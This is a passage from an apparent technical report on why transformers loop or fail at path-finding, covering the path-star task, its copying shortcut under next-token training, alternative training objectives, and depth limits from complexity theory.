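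Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0, called greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token. At temperature 1, it samples according to the model's own probabilities. Every model that Pipis and colleagues tested looped at low temperatures, and looping declined as the temperature rose.

Smaller models also looped more often. At low temperature, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Both were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on text written by this stronger "teacher" model. OpenThinker3-1.5B, another distilled model, looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on the hardest problems (51%) than on the easiest (13%).

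A student model that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues conclude that loops come largely from errors in what the student learned. In one of their examples, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to form a two-letter word and never moved on. The teacher, given the same text up to the start of the loop, continued the solution. In another example, the student made a mistake, identified the resulting contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times.

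To isolate the causes, the researchers trained small transformers of about 85 million parameters on a version of the path-star task. In this task, several arms of a graph leave one central node, and the model must reach the end of a named arm. The researchers added a start node before the centre and trained the model on walks instead of single paths. At each node, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. With five arms of four edges each, the model did not learn to tell which arm leads to the goal.

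At the centre, the model has to divide the 0.7 probability of moving forward among five arms that it can't tell apart, so each arm gets 0.14. The jump back to the start is easy to learn and keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore picks the jump every time the model reaches the centre, which creates a loop, although a perfect learner would always move forward. With only two arms, each would get 0.35 and the model would at least choose an arm.

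The trained networks' behavior largely matched this calculation. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, less than the 20% expected from picking an arm at random. On a graph with two-edge arms, the networks produced no such loops and were nearly perfectly accurate.

Raising the temperature broke the loops, but the model still had not learned which arm to choose. In a variant where the training walks also explored wrong arms, the model reached the goal 72% of the time at temperature 1, but its walks averaged 67 tokens, compared with about 25 for a perfect learner.

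Loops also appeared when nothing in the task was hard to learn. Each training walk followed a random arm to its end and returned to the centre if the arm was wrong. A model that learned this perfectly would give each of the five arms a probability of 0.2 on every visit to the centre. The trained model's probabilities were off by about 0.05, in the same direction each time, so the same arm had the highest probability in 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable arm, so the model kept returning to the same one. Its accuracy was 44%, and it visited the favoured arm almost 12 times on average.

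The model's bias toward an arm comes at least partly from what the network learned, not only from its own earlier text. The second-ranked arm also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never chooses that arm.

Here, every positive temperature tested raised accuracy to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were as short as the teacher's. Changing the training data also worked. When the training walks slightly favoured untried arms, greedy decoding stopped revisiting arms and solved every case. These figures come from a corrected version of the study, for which the researchers retrained the small networks after finding a fault in how they had processed the training text.

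Once a loop has started, repetition can strengthen it. Pipis and colleagues added endlessly looping walks to the training data for the hard task, at a rate of one example in a thousand. This had little effect at the start of an answer, but as a loop went on, the model's probability of jumping back to the start rose towards 1. Real training text also contains some passages that repeat many times, which may be why real models become more confident in a repetition the longer it lasts.

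In the version with five long arms, the network was large enough to represent the right choice, but next-token training failed to find it. The small networks reproduce two ways loops can arise, but nobody has shown how much each contributes in a commercial model. The loops CogEval found in 2023, where models circled through a graph, may have other causes, since those models were not writing long chains of thought. The open models in the looping study had at most 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones looped less, so its percentages probably overstate the problem in the strongest models of 2026.

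## How next-token training can fail to teach path-finding

The looping study gave its small networks a variant of the path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan designed in 2024 to show that next-token training can fail on a problem with a short, simple solution. Since then, other researchers have taught similar networks the task by making small changes to the training data. They disagree with Bachmann and Nagarajan about how much of the failure is due to the training objective.

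### One hard choice

Take a graph with two arms of three edges each, s→a→b→c and s→d→e→f. The prompt lists the six edges in random order, for instance

e→f, s→a, d→e, b→c, s→d, a→b

and then names the start s and the target f. The model has to write the path s, d, e, f. The node names and the order of the list change with every example, so the model has to learn a method.

The only difficult step in the answer is the one after s, where the model must choose between a and d. The edges s→a and s→d alone don't determine which node leads to f. The model could follow both arms to the end, but working backwards is quicker. Only one edge enters f, from e, and only one enters e, from d, so the model must choose d. Both methods require lookahead. After d, the model can read the rest of the path from the list, because only one edge leaves d and only one leaves e.

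Under teacher forcing, the model makes a separate prediction for each node and always receives the correct earlier ones:

| Answer so far | Node to predict | What the prediction requires |
|---|---|---|
| s | d | tracing the arm back from f |
| s, d | e | finding the edge that starts with d |
| s, d, e | f | finding the edge that starts with e |

The training loss for this example is the sum

−log P(d) − log P(e) − log P(f)

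where each probability depends on the prompt and the answer so far. A simple copying rule, which finds the edge that starts with the latest node and outputs its other end, reduces the last two terms to zero. Transformers pick up such rules early in training. After that, only the first term is left, and a model that guesses between a and d pays log 2, about 0.69, on every example. With arms of 20 nodes, the copying rule would take care of 18 of the 19 nodes after s.

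Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The horse had learned to stop when its trainer gave an involuntary cue, and it gave wrong answers when the trainer was absent. In teacher forcing, the correct earlier nodes provide the cue. When the model later writes a path on its own, it isn't given d, so it guesses a or d and follows that arm to its end. It is right half the time with two arms and a tenth of the time with ten arms.

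### Why the first node stays hard

The first term of the loss can still be reduced, so training could in principle teach the model to trace the arm back. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that it rarely will, because tracing takes several steps in a row and the guess doesn't improve until all of them are right. If each step could use any of ten rules, such as "find this node in the list and take the item two places before it", four steps would allow 10,000 combinations, only one of which produces the right first node. Training works by small improvements, and here a partly correct method is no better than guessing.

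If the model also had to work out e from f without seeing d, learning the first backward step would by itself reduce the training loss, and the model could build on it to learn the next step. The copying rule removes that benefit because it is an easier way to predict e.

Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) supported this in *The Belief State Transformer* by proving that, once a model has perfected the copying rule, learning to choose the arm is at least as hard as learning parity. Parity is the task of determining whether a list of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Changing any digit changes the answer, so a method that ignores even one digit does no better than guessing. Researchers conjecture that the number of examples needed to learn parity grows exponentially with the length of the list.

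A two-arm graph can be drawn with its nodes in an upper and a lower row, so that at each step the arms either stay in their rows or swap. The arm that ends in the upper row began there if the number of swaps is even, and in the lower row if it is odd. A solver that overlooks one swap therefore chooses the wrong arm.

### The 2024 experiments

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested it on new graphs of the same shape, so unfamiliar sizes cannot explain a failure. The graphs had 2 to 20 arms, and each arm had 5 to 20 nodes, including the start. The models were a small transformer trained from scratch, GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI had pretrained on ordinary text, and a version of Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Because some networks generalise only long after fitting their training data, the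 researchers gave the models that needed less compute up to 500 passes through the data.

None of the three did noticeably better than guessing. The table gives the percentage of correct paths for GPT-2 Large, along with results for three altered versions of training. For the version with only the first node, the result is the percentage of correct first nodes.

| Arms × nodes per arm | Guessing | Ordinary training | First node only | All nodes at once | Reversed answer |
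|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 × 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 × 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 × 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 × 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

The copying rule does harm because the model can use it to predict the later nodes, which would otherwise have helped teach the model to find the first. The harm doesn't come from the rule steering the model into a bad state, since a model trained on the first node alone has no rule to learn and still guesses.

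To train on all nodes at once, the researchers replaced the earlier answer nodes with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to work out the whole path from the graph. GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes first, working back towards the start. But the small transformer succeeded with this method only on the smallest graph, and Mamba never did. Reversing the answer to f, e, d, s worked far better, because each node then follows from a single edge. All three models were nearly perfect on every graph shape except the one with 20 arms, where only GPT-2 Large succeeded.

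Two further tests show that the models fail at the first step, not through compounding errors. When given a randomly chosen first node, they followed its arm to the end at least 95.9% of the time, except on graphs with 20 arms, where they had trouble fitting even the training data. The small transformer made hardly any mistakes when given the correct first node, even on arms of 40 nodes.

A program that rejected paths with the wrong ending would soon get a correct one here, because the model picks among only a few arms. But the program would be using trial and error to make up for the missing lookahead. On a route with ten two-way choices, a random guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right.

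### Small changes that make the task learnable

Arvid Frydenlund set out to refute the claim that next-token training is at fault. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, he trained small eight-layer transformers on 100 million graphs, generating new ones throughout training. The original design used a fixed set of 200,000 graphs, with node names drawn from 100 numbers. A graph with two arms of five nodes has nine nodes, and Frydenlund's formula gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to name them and pick a target. A model can fit 200,000 of these through accidental patterns. Frydenlund used only as many names as nodes, which reduces the possibilities to 725,760.

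This was not enough. With the original kind of training, the networks still failed on graphs of nine nodes. Several other changes did work on small graphs:

- **Edge order.** Frydenlund listed the edges of each arm in order from the start outwards, mixed in with the edges of the other arms. A transformer of this kind only passes information forwards through the text, so with a fully shuffled list it needs different rules depending on whether d→e comes before or after e→f. Part of the difficulty therefore has nothing to do with planning.
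- **Masking.** During training, he hid some of the earlier answer nodes or replaced them with random ones. If the model can't see d, it has to find e by stepping back from f, which is also half of the work needed to find d.
- **Varied targets.** The question sometimes named a node partway along the arm. If the target is e, the model needs one backward step instead of two.
- **Varied lengths.** Training on arms of different lengths gives the same mixture of easy and hard cases.
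- **Trees.** He trained on graphs that branch repeatedly on the way to the target, then tested on path-star graphs.

All of these use ordinary next-token training. Frydenlund also had models rank the remaining nodes of the path, so that after s the model had to score d above e, e above f, and all three above every other node. This worked too, but he points out that this training is no longer strictly next-token prediction.

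He argues that each change helps by splitting the task into subtasks that the model can learn one after another. In the original task, every example needs the same number of backward steps, so there are no easier cases to start from. On this account, the copying rule is not the decisive obstacle, because with varied targets or lengths, models can still use it for every node after the first, yet they learn the task.

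In one failed experiment, Frydenlund asked models to write down, before answering, the first node of every arm next to the last node of the same arm. Only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task. The models could identify the first and last nodes, and could even sort one of the groups by number, but they failed to pair them up. Pairing them requires only following edges, with no choice between arms. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm, not planning.

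Bachmann and Nagarajan also attribute the difficulty to chaining the backward steps, but the two sides disagree about the remedy. Frydenlund's results show that next-token training can teach this task, and they suggest that failures come partly from the training data, not only from the objective. They don't show that next-token training is as efficient as the alternatives.

Small differences in set-up can reverse a result. Hu and colleagues also tried replacing the target with an intermediate node and reported that it failed. When Frydenlund repeated his own version under the original conditions, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, so a single run would most likely have failed.

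### Why the gains shrank on larger graphs

Every method became less reliable as Frydenlund added arms or made them longer. He tested up to 5 arms and up to 15 nodes per arm, stopping when runs no longer succeeded. His explanations for the drop in reliability are partly conjecture.

Longer arms need more backward steps. If each layer traces one edge, eight layers cannot cover the longest arms. In theory, a faster method needs a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the arm's length, but it is unclear how hard that method is to learn. Adding more arms doesn't lengthen the trace, so failures on graphs with more arms may have a different cause.

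The model also learns slowly with some of the changes. With varied targets or lengths, the first node is still the only one in each example that requires lookahead, so most of the training signal still reinforces the copying rule. Masking adds useful predictions to each example, but the model can work forwards from a visible node instead of backwards from the target. It isn't clear that practice in one direction helps with the other.

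Frydenlund suspects that graphs with more varied shapes would provide better subtasks. But another group that used such graphs ran into a similar limit, so varying the shapes alone is unlikely to solve the problem. He correctly argues that he did not need large graphs to refute a claim of impossibility, but the limit still matters for anyone who wants a model to handle a graph of 100 nodes.

### Changing the objective

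Hu and colleagues keep the original task but train the model to predict both the token after a given beginning and the token before a given ending. In the example, if the beginning is the prompt followed by s and the ending is f, the model has to predict d as the node after s and e as the node before f. If the ending is e, f, it has to predict d as the node before e. The copying rule doesn't work for predicting the node before an ending, because the model doesn't see the node before the one it has to predict.

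A text of 100 tokens contains about 5,000 such pairs of beginnings and endings, so it supplies far more training signal than 100 next-token predictions. The model solved all three graph shapes tested: two arms of 5 nodes, five arms of 5 nodes, and two arms of 20 nodes. Ordinary training did no better than chance on any of them, and predicting the whole path at once worked only on the smallest. When Hu and colleagues removed either the backward prediction or the part of the network that processes the ending, accuracy fell to chance.

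A simpler idea is to keep the training objective and show part of the answer earlier. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copy a later piece of the path to a point before the hard choice and put it between special markers. The example answer s, d, e, f becomes s, [e], d, e, f. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model that had already learned from ordinary text, on an equal mix of altered and unaltered examples.

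Ordinary next-token training left this model at chance on all four shapes. After training with the inserted nodes, it solved graphs with 2, 5 and 20 arms of 5 nodes perfectly, even when it generated answers in the usual way, without an inserted node. On graphs with two arms of 10 nodes, it remained at chance when generating answers in the usual way, but reached 91% when it first generated a later part of the path.

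The same method also helped with finding groups of nodes that can all reach one another, a problem closer to cycle detection. On graphs of 15 nodes, accuracy rose from 27% to only 48%, or 51% when the model wrote a future step first.

Thankaraj and colleagues also tested stories, which Bachmann and Nagarajan had suggested as a second case. A model might learn to write a plot's resolution from the preceding text without learning to plan it. When the new model was given a sentence to aim for, GPT-4 preferred its stories to those of an ordinary model with examples in its prompt 77% of the time. Without such a goal, GPT-4 preferred them only 40% of the time, so the new model's better results on path-star graphs did not carry over to stories in general.

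Multi-token prediction, which some large models already use in training, adds extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models this way but tested them using only the ordinary next-token output. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, accuracy with next-token training stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data or model size. When models were trained to predict one extra token, accuracy reached 100% with 500,000 examples.

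They then removed the shortcut by using binary trees, where the path branches at every intermediate node and copying a single edge never determines the next step. Next-token training began to work, and it improved with more data and larger models. Multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model, so its advantage cannot come only from blocking the shortcut.

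The gains depend on the problem. On 3-SAT, a form of the satisfiability problem that underlies circular statements, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 28% with two tokens, 83% with five and 87% with seven. On Countdown, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose only from 60% to 65%.

To explain the effect, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a very small graph. In their example, the edges are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, and the correct path from start 3 to target 0 is 3, 6, 0. The extra output reads only the first layer and has to predict 0, two places ahead, which teaches the first layer to attend to the target. The second layer then only needs to find the edge that ends in 0, which gives 6. Next-token training mixes the signals for the two layers, and neither learns its part.

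Bachmann and Nagarajan expected ordinary training to work on arms this short, and the networks in the looping study did learn two-edge arms. Next-token training may therefore have failed on this graph because the network was simplified. Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer on five arms of five nodes each, so the backward method is not specific to the simplified network.

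*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that three of these objectives, including multi-token prediction and the method of Hu and colleagues, consistently made models worse at predicting the next token. A developer would have to weigh this drawback against better lookahead.

### Graphs the model has memorised

The outcome is very different if the graph is in the model's weights instead of its prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models on one fixed path-star graph with up to 50,000 nodes. The training data included every edge as a separate example, in both directions, and complete paths for 75% of the arms. The researchers then tested the models on paths along the remaining arms.

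Next-token training reached up to 100% accuracy on graphs where a guess would be right as rarely as once in 10,000 attempts. It succeeded even when the model was trained only on the first node of each path. When the researchers put the graph in the prompt, they reproduced the original failure.

The models gave nodes on the same arm similar internal representations, so they could choose the first node with one comparison, by finding which neighbour of the start is most similar to the target. Models learned these representations even when trained on single edges, without any path-finding examples, and the researchers cannot fully explain why.

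Next-token training can therefore teach lookahead over a familiar graph. A benchmark that puts a new edge list in every prompt is harder, because the model has had no chance to arrange the nodes in advance. This kind of memory is also approximate, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that it may produce false associations, which could matter for facts learned in training but not for a random graph the model has never seen.

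### What carries over to large models

All of these experiments trained models far smaller than the strongest ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan say that they had not shown the failure in very large models and did not know whether it affects ordinary text. The largest model in the later studies, Llama-3.2-3B, solved graphs with two and five arms of 5 nodes each after ordinary next-token training, which the 1B model and a smaller Qwen model could not do. It still guessed on graphs with 20 arms of 5 nodes and with two arms of 10. Larger models may fail only on larger graphs, but three models from two families are little evidence for a trend.

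Large models also learn from far more varied text, including short and long chains, branching structures and worked solutions, which is roughly what Frydenlund had to add by hand. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) argues from studies of models' internal states that next-token training can produce models that plan ahead, but its evidence concerns language in general, not searches through a new graph.

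A chain of thought is a more direct solution. The model can write f, e, d before its answer, which turns the hard problem into the reversed one that all three models learned in 2024. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write such steps if it rewards them. Rewarding only the final answer of a model that writes no steps would not help much, because marking the answer right or wrong gives no more information about the choice between a and d than the first term of the loss does.

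Next-token training may still affect which steps a model learns to write. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) describes small models trained on shortest-path problems with written solutions. The models became more confident on inefficient solutions than on efficient ones, although both were correct. Longer solutions are also a problem on large graphs, where answers can run into a length limit.

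The task is also a poor model of invented edges. When a network that has learned the copying rule guesses the wrong arm, it follows real edges to the wrong end, s→a→b→c in the example. It would invent an edge only if it forced the path to finish at f, giving s→a→b→f. In the 2024 tests, the models almost always followed the real edges. The path-star failure can explain a wrong turn or a missed shorter route in a model that answers immediately, but not why reasoning models add an edge between the last two nodes of a colouring problem.

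Changing the objective has not removed that error either. DeepSeek used multi-token prediction to train DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1. In the colouring experiments, invented edges still accounted for most of DeepSeek-R1's false "impossible" answers in the mathematical wording.

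## How far a fixed number of layers can search

A model that answers immediately has to choose the first node of a path in a single pass through its layers. A shortage of layers cannot explain the failures on the smallest path-star graphs, because tracing back from the target to the right first node takes three steps there and Frydenlund's networks had eight layers. On longer paths a network can run out of layers, and the length at which this happens depends on how many steps it can trace per layer.

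### Joining stretches of path

Suppose a model is given the chain v0→v1→…→v16, with its 16 edges listed in random order, and asked whether a path leads from v0 to v16. A network that follows one edge per layer needs 16 layers. Path doubling is faster because it works on the whole chain at once. Each node first records the node one edge ahead of it. In each later round, every node looks up the node it has recorded and replaces its own record with that node's record.

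| Doublings | Node recorded at v0 | Source of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | v1 | the edge list |
| 1 | v2 | the record at v1 |
| 2 | v4 | the record at v2 |
| 3 | v8 | the record at v4 |
| 4 | v16 | the record at v8 |

Reach grows from 1 edge to 2, 4, 8 and 16, so four doublings cover the chain and ten would cover 1,024 edges. Attention makes this possible because it can move information between any two positions in the text in one layer. Graph neural networks pass messages only along edges, so they can't double their reach this way. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that the number of layers graph neural networks need at a modest width grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of edges.

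In a graph with branches, one node can reach many others, so a single record per node is not enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, keep a record for every pair of nodes instead. Let Bₖ(i, j) mean that a path of at most 2ᵏ edges leads from i to j. Then

B₀(i, j) holds if i→j is an edge or i = j

Bₖ₊₁(i, j) holds if, for some node m, both Bₖ(i, m) and Bₖ(m, j) hold

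They prove that a transformer can carry out this calculation on directed and undirected graphs with 18 layers plus two for each doubling. A graph of 128 nodes needs seven doublings and so 32 layers, the depth of the smaller Llama 3.1 models. With 80 layers, the depth of a larger Llama 3.1 model, the limit is 2.1 billion nodes, which they call practically unbounded.

The 128-node figure doesn't account for the text positions the construction needs, which are one for every pair of nodes and a blank one for every group of three. For 128 nodes, that is more than two million positions, far more than an ordinary prompt has. The figure is therefore not a prediction of what Llama can do. It also isn't an upper bound, because a better construction might need fewer layers or positions.

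### Could fewer layers be enough?

*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) sorts graph problems by the size of transformer that can solve them. In the table, N is the total number of nodes and edges, and width is how many numbers the network keeps for each token.

| Class | Examples | Size that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | counting edges, checking whether an edge exists | one layer, with width growing like log N |
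| Parallelizable | connectivity without edge directions, cycle detection, minimum spanning forest | about log N layers, with width growing like a small power of N |
| Search | shortest path, diameter, reachability along directed edges | about log N layers, with width growing slightly faster than √N |

They also show that connectivity requires a number of layers at least proportional to log N if the network is narrow, meaning that its width grows only like a small power of N, and the one-cycle versus two-cycle conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns graphs that are either one ring of n nodes or two separate rings of n/2. Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so no small neighbourhood reveals which case it is. According to the conjecture, if many computers with small memories share the graph and exchange messages in rounds, they need a number of rounds proportional to log n to tell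 the cases apart. A layer of a narrow transformer does about as much as a few such rounds, so the network needs about log n layers too.

The minimum depth a narrow network needs for directed graphs is not known. Sanford and colleagues also left open whether blank tokens could replace the extra width in the search class. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction seems to show that they can for reachability, but it uses millions of blank positions.

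Checking whether an edge exists is in the easiest class, so a shortage of layers is a poor explanation for why models invent edges. The classes also don't predict the scores of reasoning models. Finding a minimum spanning tree is in an easier class than finding a diameter, but on large GrAlgoBench graphs Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far lower on the family of tasks that includes spanning trees than on the one that includes diameters. These models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so theorems about a single forward pass don't apply to them.

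### The argument from circuit complexity

More broadly, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. Each gate can test whether at least a given number of its inputs are on. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the transformer stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows as a power of the input length.

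Directed reachability belongs to NL, the class of problems that a program can solve with very little memory if it may guess its steps and only one sequence of guesses has to succeed. It is among the hardest problems in NL because every other one can be rewritten as a reachability problem, so if TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NL. Most researchers think this very unlikely, but no one has proved it impossible.

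The question was still open in August 2026. Several other questions in complexity theory were settled that autumn. In October, OpenAI proved that L = BPL, which means that access to random numbers adds no power to a program with very little memory. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, calls it one of the great conjectures of its kind. Later that month, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists some of the many hardness results that depended on it. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. None of these three results compares TC⁰ with NL.

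The refutation is still a reason for some caution, because researchers had relied on that hypothesis for decades. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the November proofs. A similarly small drop in confidence seems right for the belief that TC⁰ is too weak for reachability.

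Even a proof that graph search lies outside TC⁰ would explain little about a wrong answer on a 20-node graph. It would rule out a single network that works on graphs of every size, but Merrill and Sabharwal's construction shows that a network of ordinary depth can, given enough room, search every graph up to a certain size.

Statements about other statements can be harder than graphs. If each statement concerns only the next one, as in "B is false" and "C is false", doubling still works, because two reversals in a row cancel out and the network can merge neighbouring links in pairs. If a statement combines several others with "and" and "or", working out the truth values is the same problem as evaluating a logic circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that no transformer with a logarithmic number of layers can do this for all sizes unless every problem that an ordinary computer solves quickly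 can also be split into fast parallel work, which few researchers expect. A model may therefore be unable to work through a long set of such statements in one pass, even if they contain no circle.

### What a chain of thought adds

A transformer runs all its layers again for each token it writes, so a 32-layer model that writes 300 tokens runs 9,600 layers in sequence. However, only the written token carries the top layer's result into the next pass. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites Feng and colleagues (2023) and earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal as showing that these extra passes extend what a transformer can compute.

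Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if its chain of thought grows only logarithmically with the input length. With two possible tokens and ten steps, for example, there are 1,024 possible chains, and a circuit can check them all in parallel. The chain has to grow faster than logarithmically for the model to go beyond TC⁰, whereas logarithmic growth in the number of layers is enough.

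A model can replace layers with written steps, for example by writing out a depth-first search. The search moves from the current node to a neighbour it has not visited, and goes back one step when none is left. It enters each node except the start at most once and backtracks from it at most once, so a graph of n nodes takes at most 2(n − 1) moves. For 128 nodes that is at most 254 moves, compared with seven doublings inside the network. But each move only requires the model to find the edges that leave the current node, rule out the nodes already on the page, and return to the previous node if none remain.

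A full search of one of GrAlgoBench's largest graphs, which have 160 nodes, takes at most 318 moves, well within the answer limit of 32,768 tokens. The benchmark's tasks involve more than one such search, but the reasoning models tested still had room for many times the number of steps that the theory requires. Their mistakes in carrying out a known method must have a cause other than the number of layers.

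### One layer, two layers and lookahead

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) show how the network size needed for a single move of depth-first search depends on the number of layers. They measure size as the number of attention heads (the separate attention operations in one layer) times the width times the number of bits per value. With one layer, the size must grow like N² on graphs with many edges, where N here is the number of nodes. With two layers, N log N is enough. For a graph of 100 nodes, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 for one layer and about 660 for two.

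The one-layer bound applies even to the task of naming the other end of the only edge that leaves a given node, which is the copying rule from the path-star task. The two ends of an edge are separate tokens in the prompt. A single attention layer has to select the right end token before any layer has combined it with the edge's start token, so it must bring nearly the whole edge list to the answer position.

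In the two-layer network, the first layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The token for the end of an edge then carries the whole edge. The second layer has two heads, which score the possible moves:

- The forward head gives a high score to every node that an edge from the current node leads to, and cancels the score of every node already in the written search.
- The backtracking head gives a lower score to the node from which the search first arrived.

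The network always gives the highest score to an unvisited neighbour if there is one, and otherwise to the node to go back to. Its width has to grow with N because it must keep track of which nodes it has visited, and N nodes allow 2ᴺ possible sets of visited nodes.

Commercial models have dozens of layers, so the difference between one layer and two doesn't limit them. Ma and Sojoudi's theorem about deeper networks is more relevant. For every k of 3 or more, they construct a k-layer network that looks ahead before each move. It moves to an unvisited neighbour from which the target can be reached in at most 2ᵏ⁻³ edges, if there is one, and otherwise does ordinary depth-first search. The limit is 1 edge for three layers, 2 for four, 4 for five and 32 for eight.

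Searching further ahead does not always give a shorter path. In the five-node graph from the start of the report, A leads to B and E, E leads straight to D, and B leads to D through C. When asked for a path from A to D, the three-layer network finds that only E is one edge from the target and writes A→E→D, the shortest path. The four-layer network checks two edges ahead, so both B and E qualify. It takes the first in alphabetical order and writes A→B→C→D. Ma and Sojoudi note that the test checks whether the target is within range, not which neighbour is closest, so it guarantees neither a shortest path nor a quicker search.

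These look-ahead networks also let every token attend to later tokens. Language models can't do this, but Sanford and colleagues show that they can make up for it with extra blank tokens, about as many per layer as there are tokens in the input.

### What models manage without writing

Merrill and Sabharwal measured how many steps trained transformers can carry out without writing any of them down. Each input was a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, and at every position the network had to give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. They trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences and recorded the largest number of rearrangements that the best network of each depth could combine with at least 95% accuracy.

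Six layers can handle about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310, according to the fitted curve. Each doubling of the number of rearrangements required 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the paper's own construction, so training appears to have found something like the doubling method. Widening the networks helped far less, with an eightfold increase raising the limit for six layers from about 9 rearrangements to about 30.

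Sanford and colleagues trained a transformer with 60 million parameters to answer questions about graphs. After 100,000 examples, it answered 98% of connectivity questions and 97% of shortest-path questions correctly. After only 1,000 examples, it scored 93% on connectivity and 57% on shortest paths, which is consistent with their placing shortest paths in a harder class. The connectivity scores overstate the transformer's ability, though. A simple graph neural network scored 83.8% on connectivity with either 1,000 or 100,000 examples, which suggests that most of the questions have the same answer. The questions also used random graphs with short cycles, unlike the long chains and rings on which depth matters most.

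Larger models also seem to manage only a few steps without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4 made far fewer errors on the flight questions when it reasoned step by step. Bae measured a truth signal before models began to write, and it was clear only for statements that propagation settles in one round.

### Learning to search from written searches

Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can find suitable settings for the two-layer searcher, whereas a construction shows only that such settings exist. They fixed the first layer and part of the second, and trained only the numbers that determine where the second layer's two heads attend. The training examples are written searches of a single kind of graph, in which a short chain leads to a hub with several dead ends. Each search visits every dead end and returns to the hub each time. Only the node names change between examples.

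The proof uses gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. As training goes on, the error shrinks towards zero on every directed graph with the same number of nodes as the training graphs, including graphs with cycles, which never appear in training. The proof assistant Lean has checked all the theorems. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the trained network eventually chose a correct move in all 64,325 test positions, taken from 300 random graphs. Positions with an edge back to the node the search came from, where both heads add to that node's score, took about 500 times as much training as the rest.

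The training objective here is the same next-token prediction that failed on the path-star task, but these examples contain the whole search, including dead ends and backtracking, so no single token requires lookahead. The path-star examples contain only the finished path.

The result is also narrow because the starting values are chosen to suit the proof, most of the network does not change during training, and the test graphs are no larger than the training graphs. Ma and Sojoudi do not prove whether training would find the deeper, look-ahead networks. For connectivity, the answer depends on the training data, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data*.

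## Shortcuts learned from the training data

A network can have enough layers for a problem and still learn a rule that works only on graphs like its training examples. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to identify which pairs of nodes in a 20-node graph have a path between them. A graph counted as solved only if the answers for all its pairs were correct. The networks solved nearly every new random graph of the kind they had trained on, but almost none made up of two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate cliques (groups in which every node is joined to every other). Neither adding layers nor searching extensively for better training settings fixed this.

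### A reach that triples with each layer

Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer to find out what two layers can do. The model receives the graph as a table of which nodes are joined, and each node starts with a record of itself and its neighbours. In every layer, each node compares its record with all the others and copies those that overlap its own. If the records extend r edges, two of them overlap when their nodes are at most 2r edges apart. The copied record extends another r edges, so the reach grows from r to 3r. Path doubling joins two stretches at a time instead of three, so its reach only grows from r to 2r.

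The reach is therefore 3 edges after one layer, 9 after two and 3ᴸ after L layers. On a chain of ten edges, v0 to v10, the record of v0 grows like this:

| Stage | Nodes in v0's record | Source of the furthest node |
|---|---|---|
| Input | v0 and v1 | the edge between v0 and v1 |
| After layer 1 | v0 to v3 | the record of v2 |
| After layer 2 | v0 to v9 | the record of v6 |

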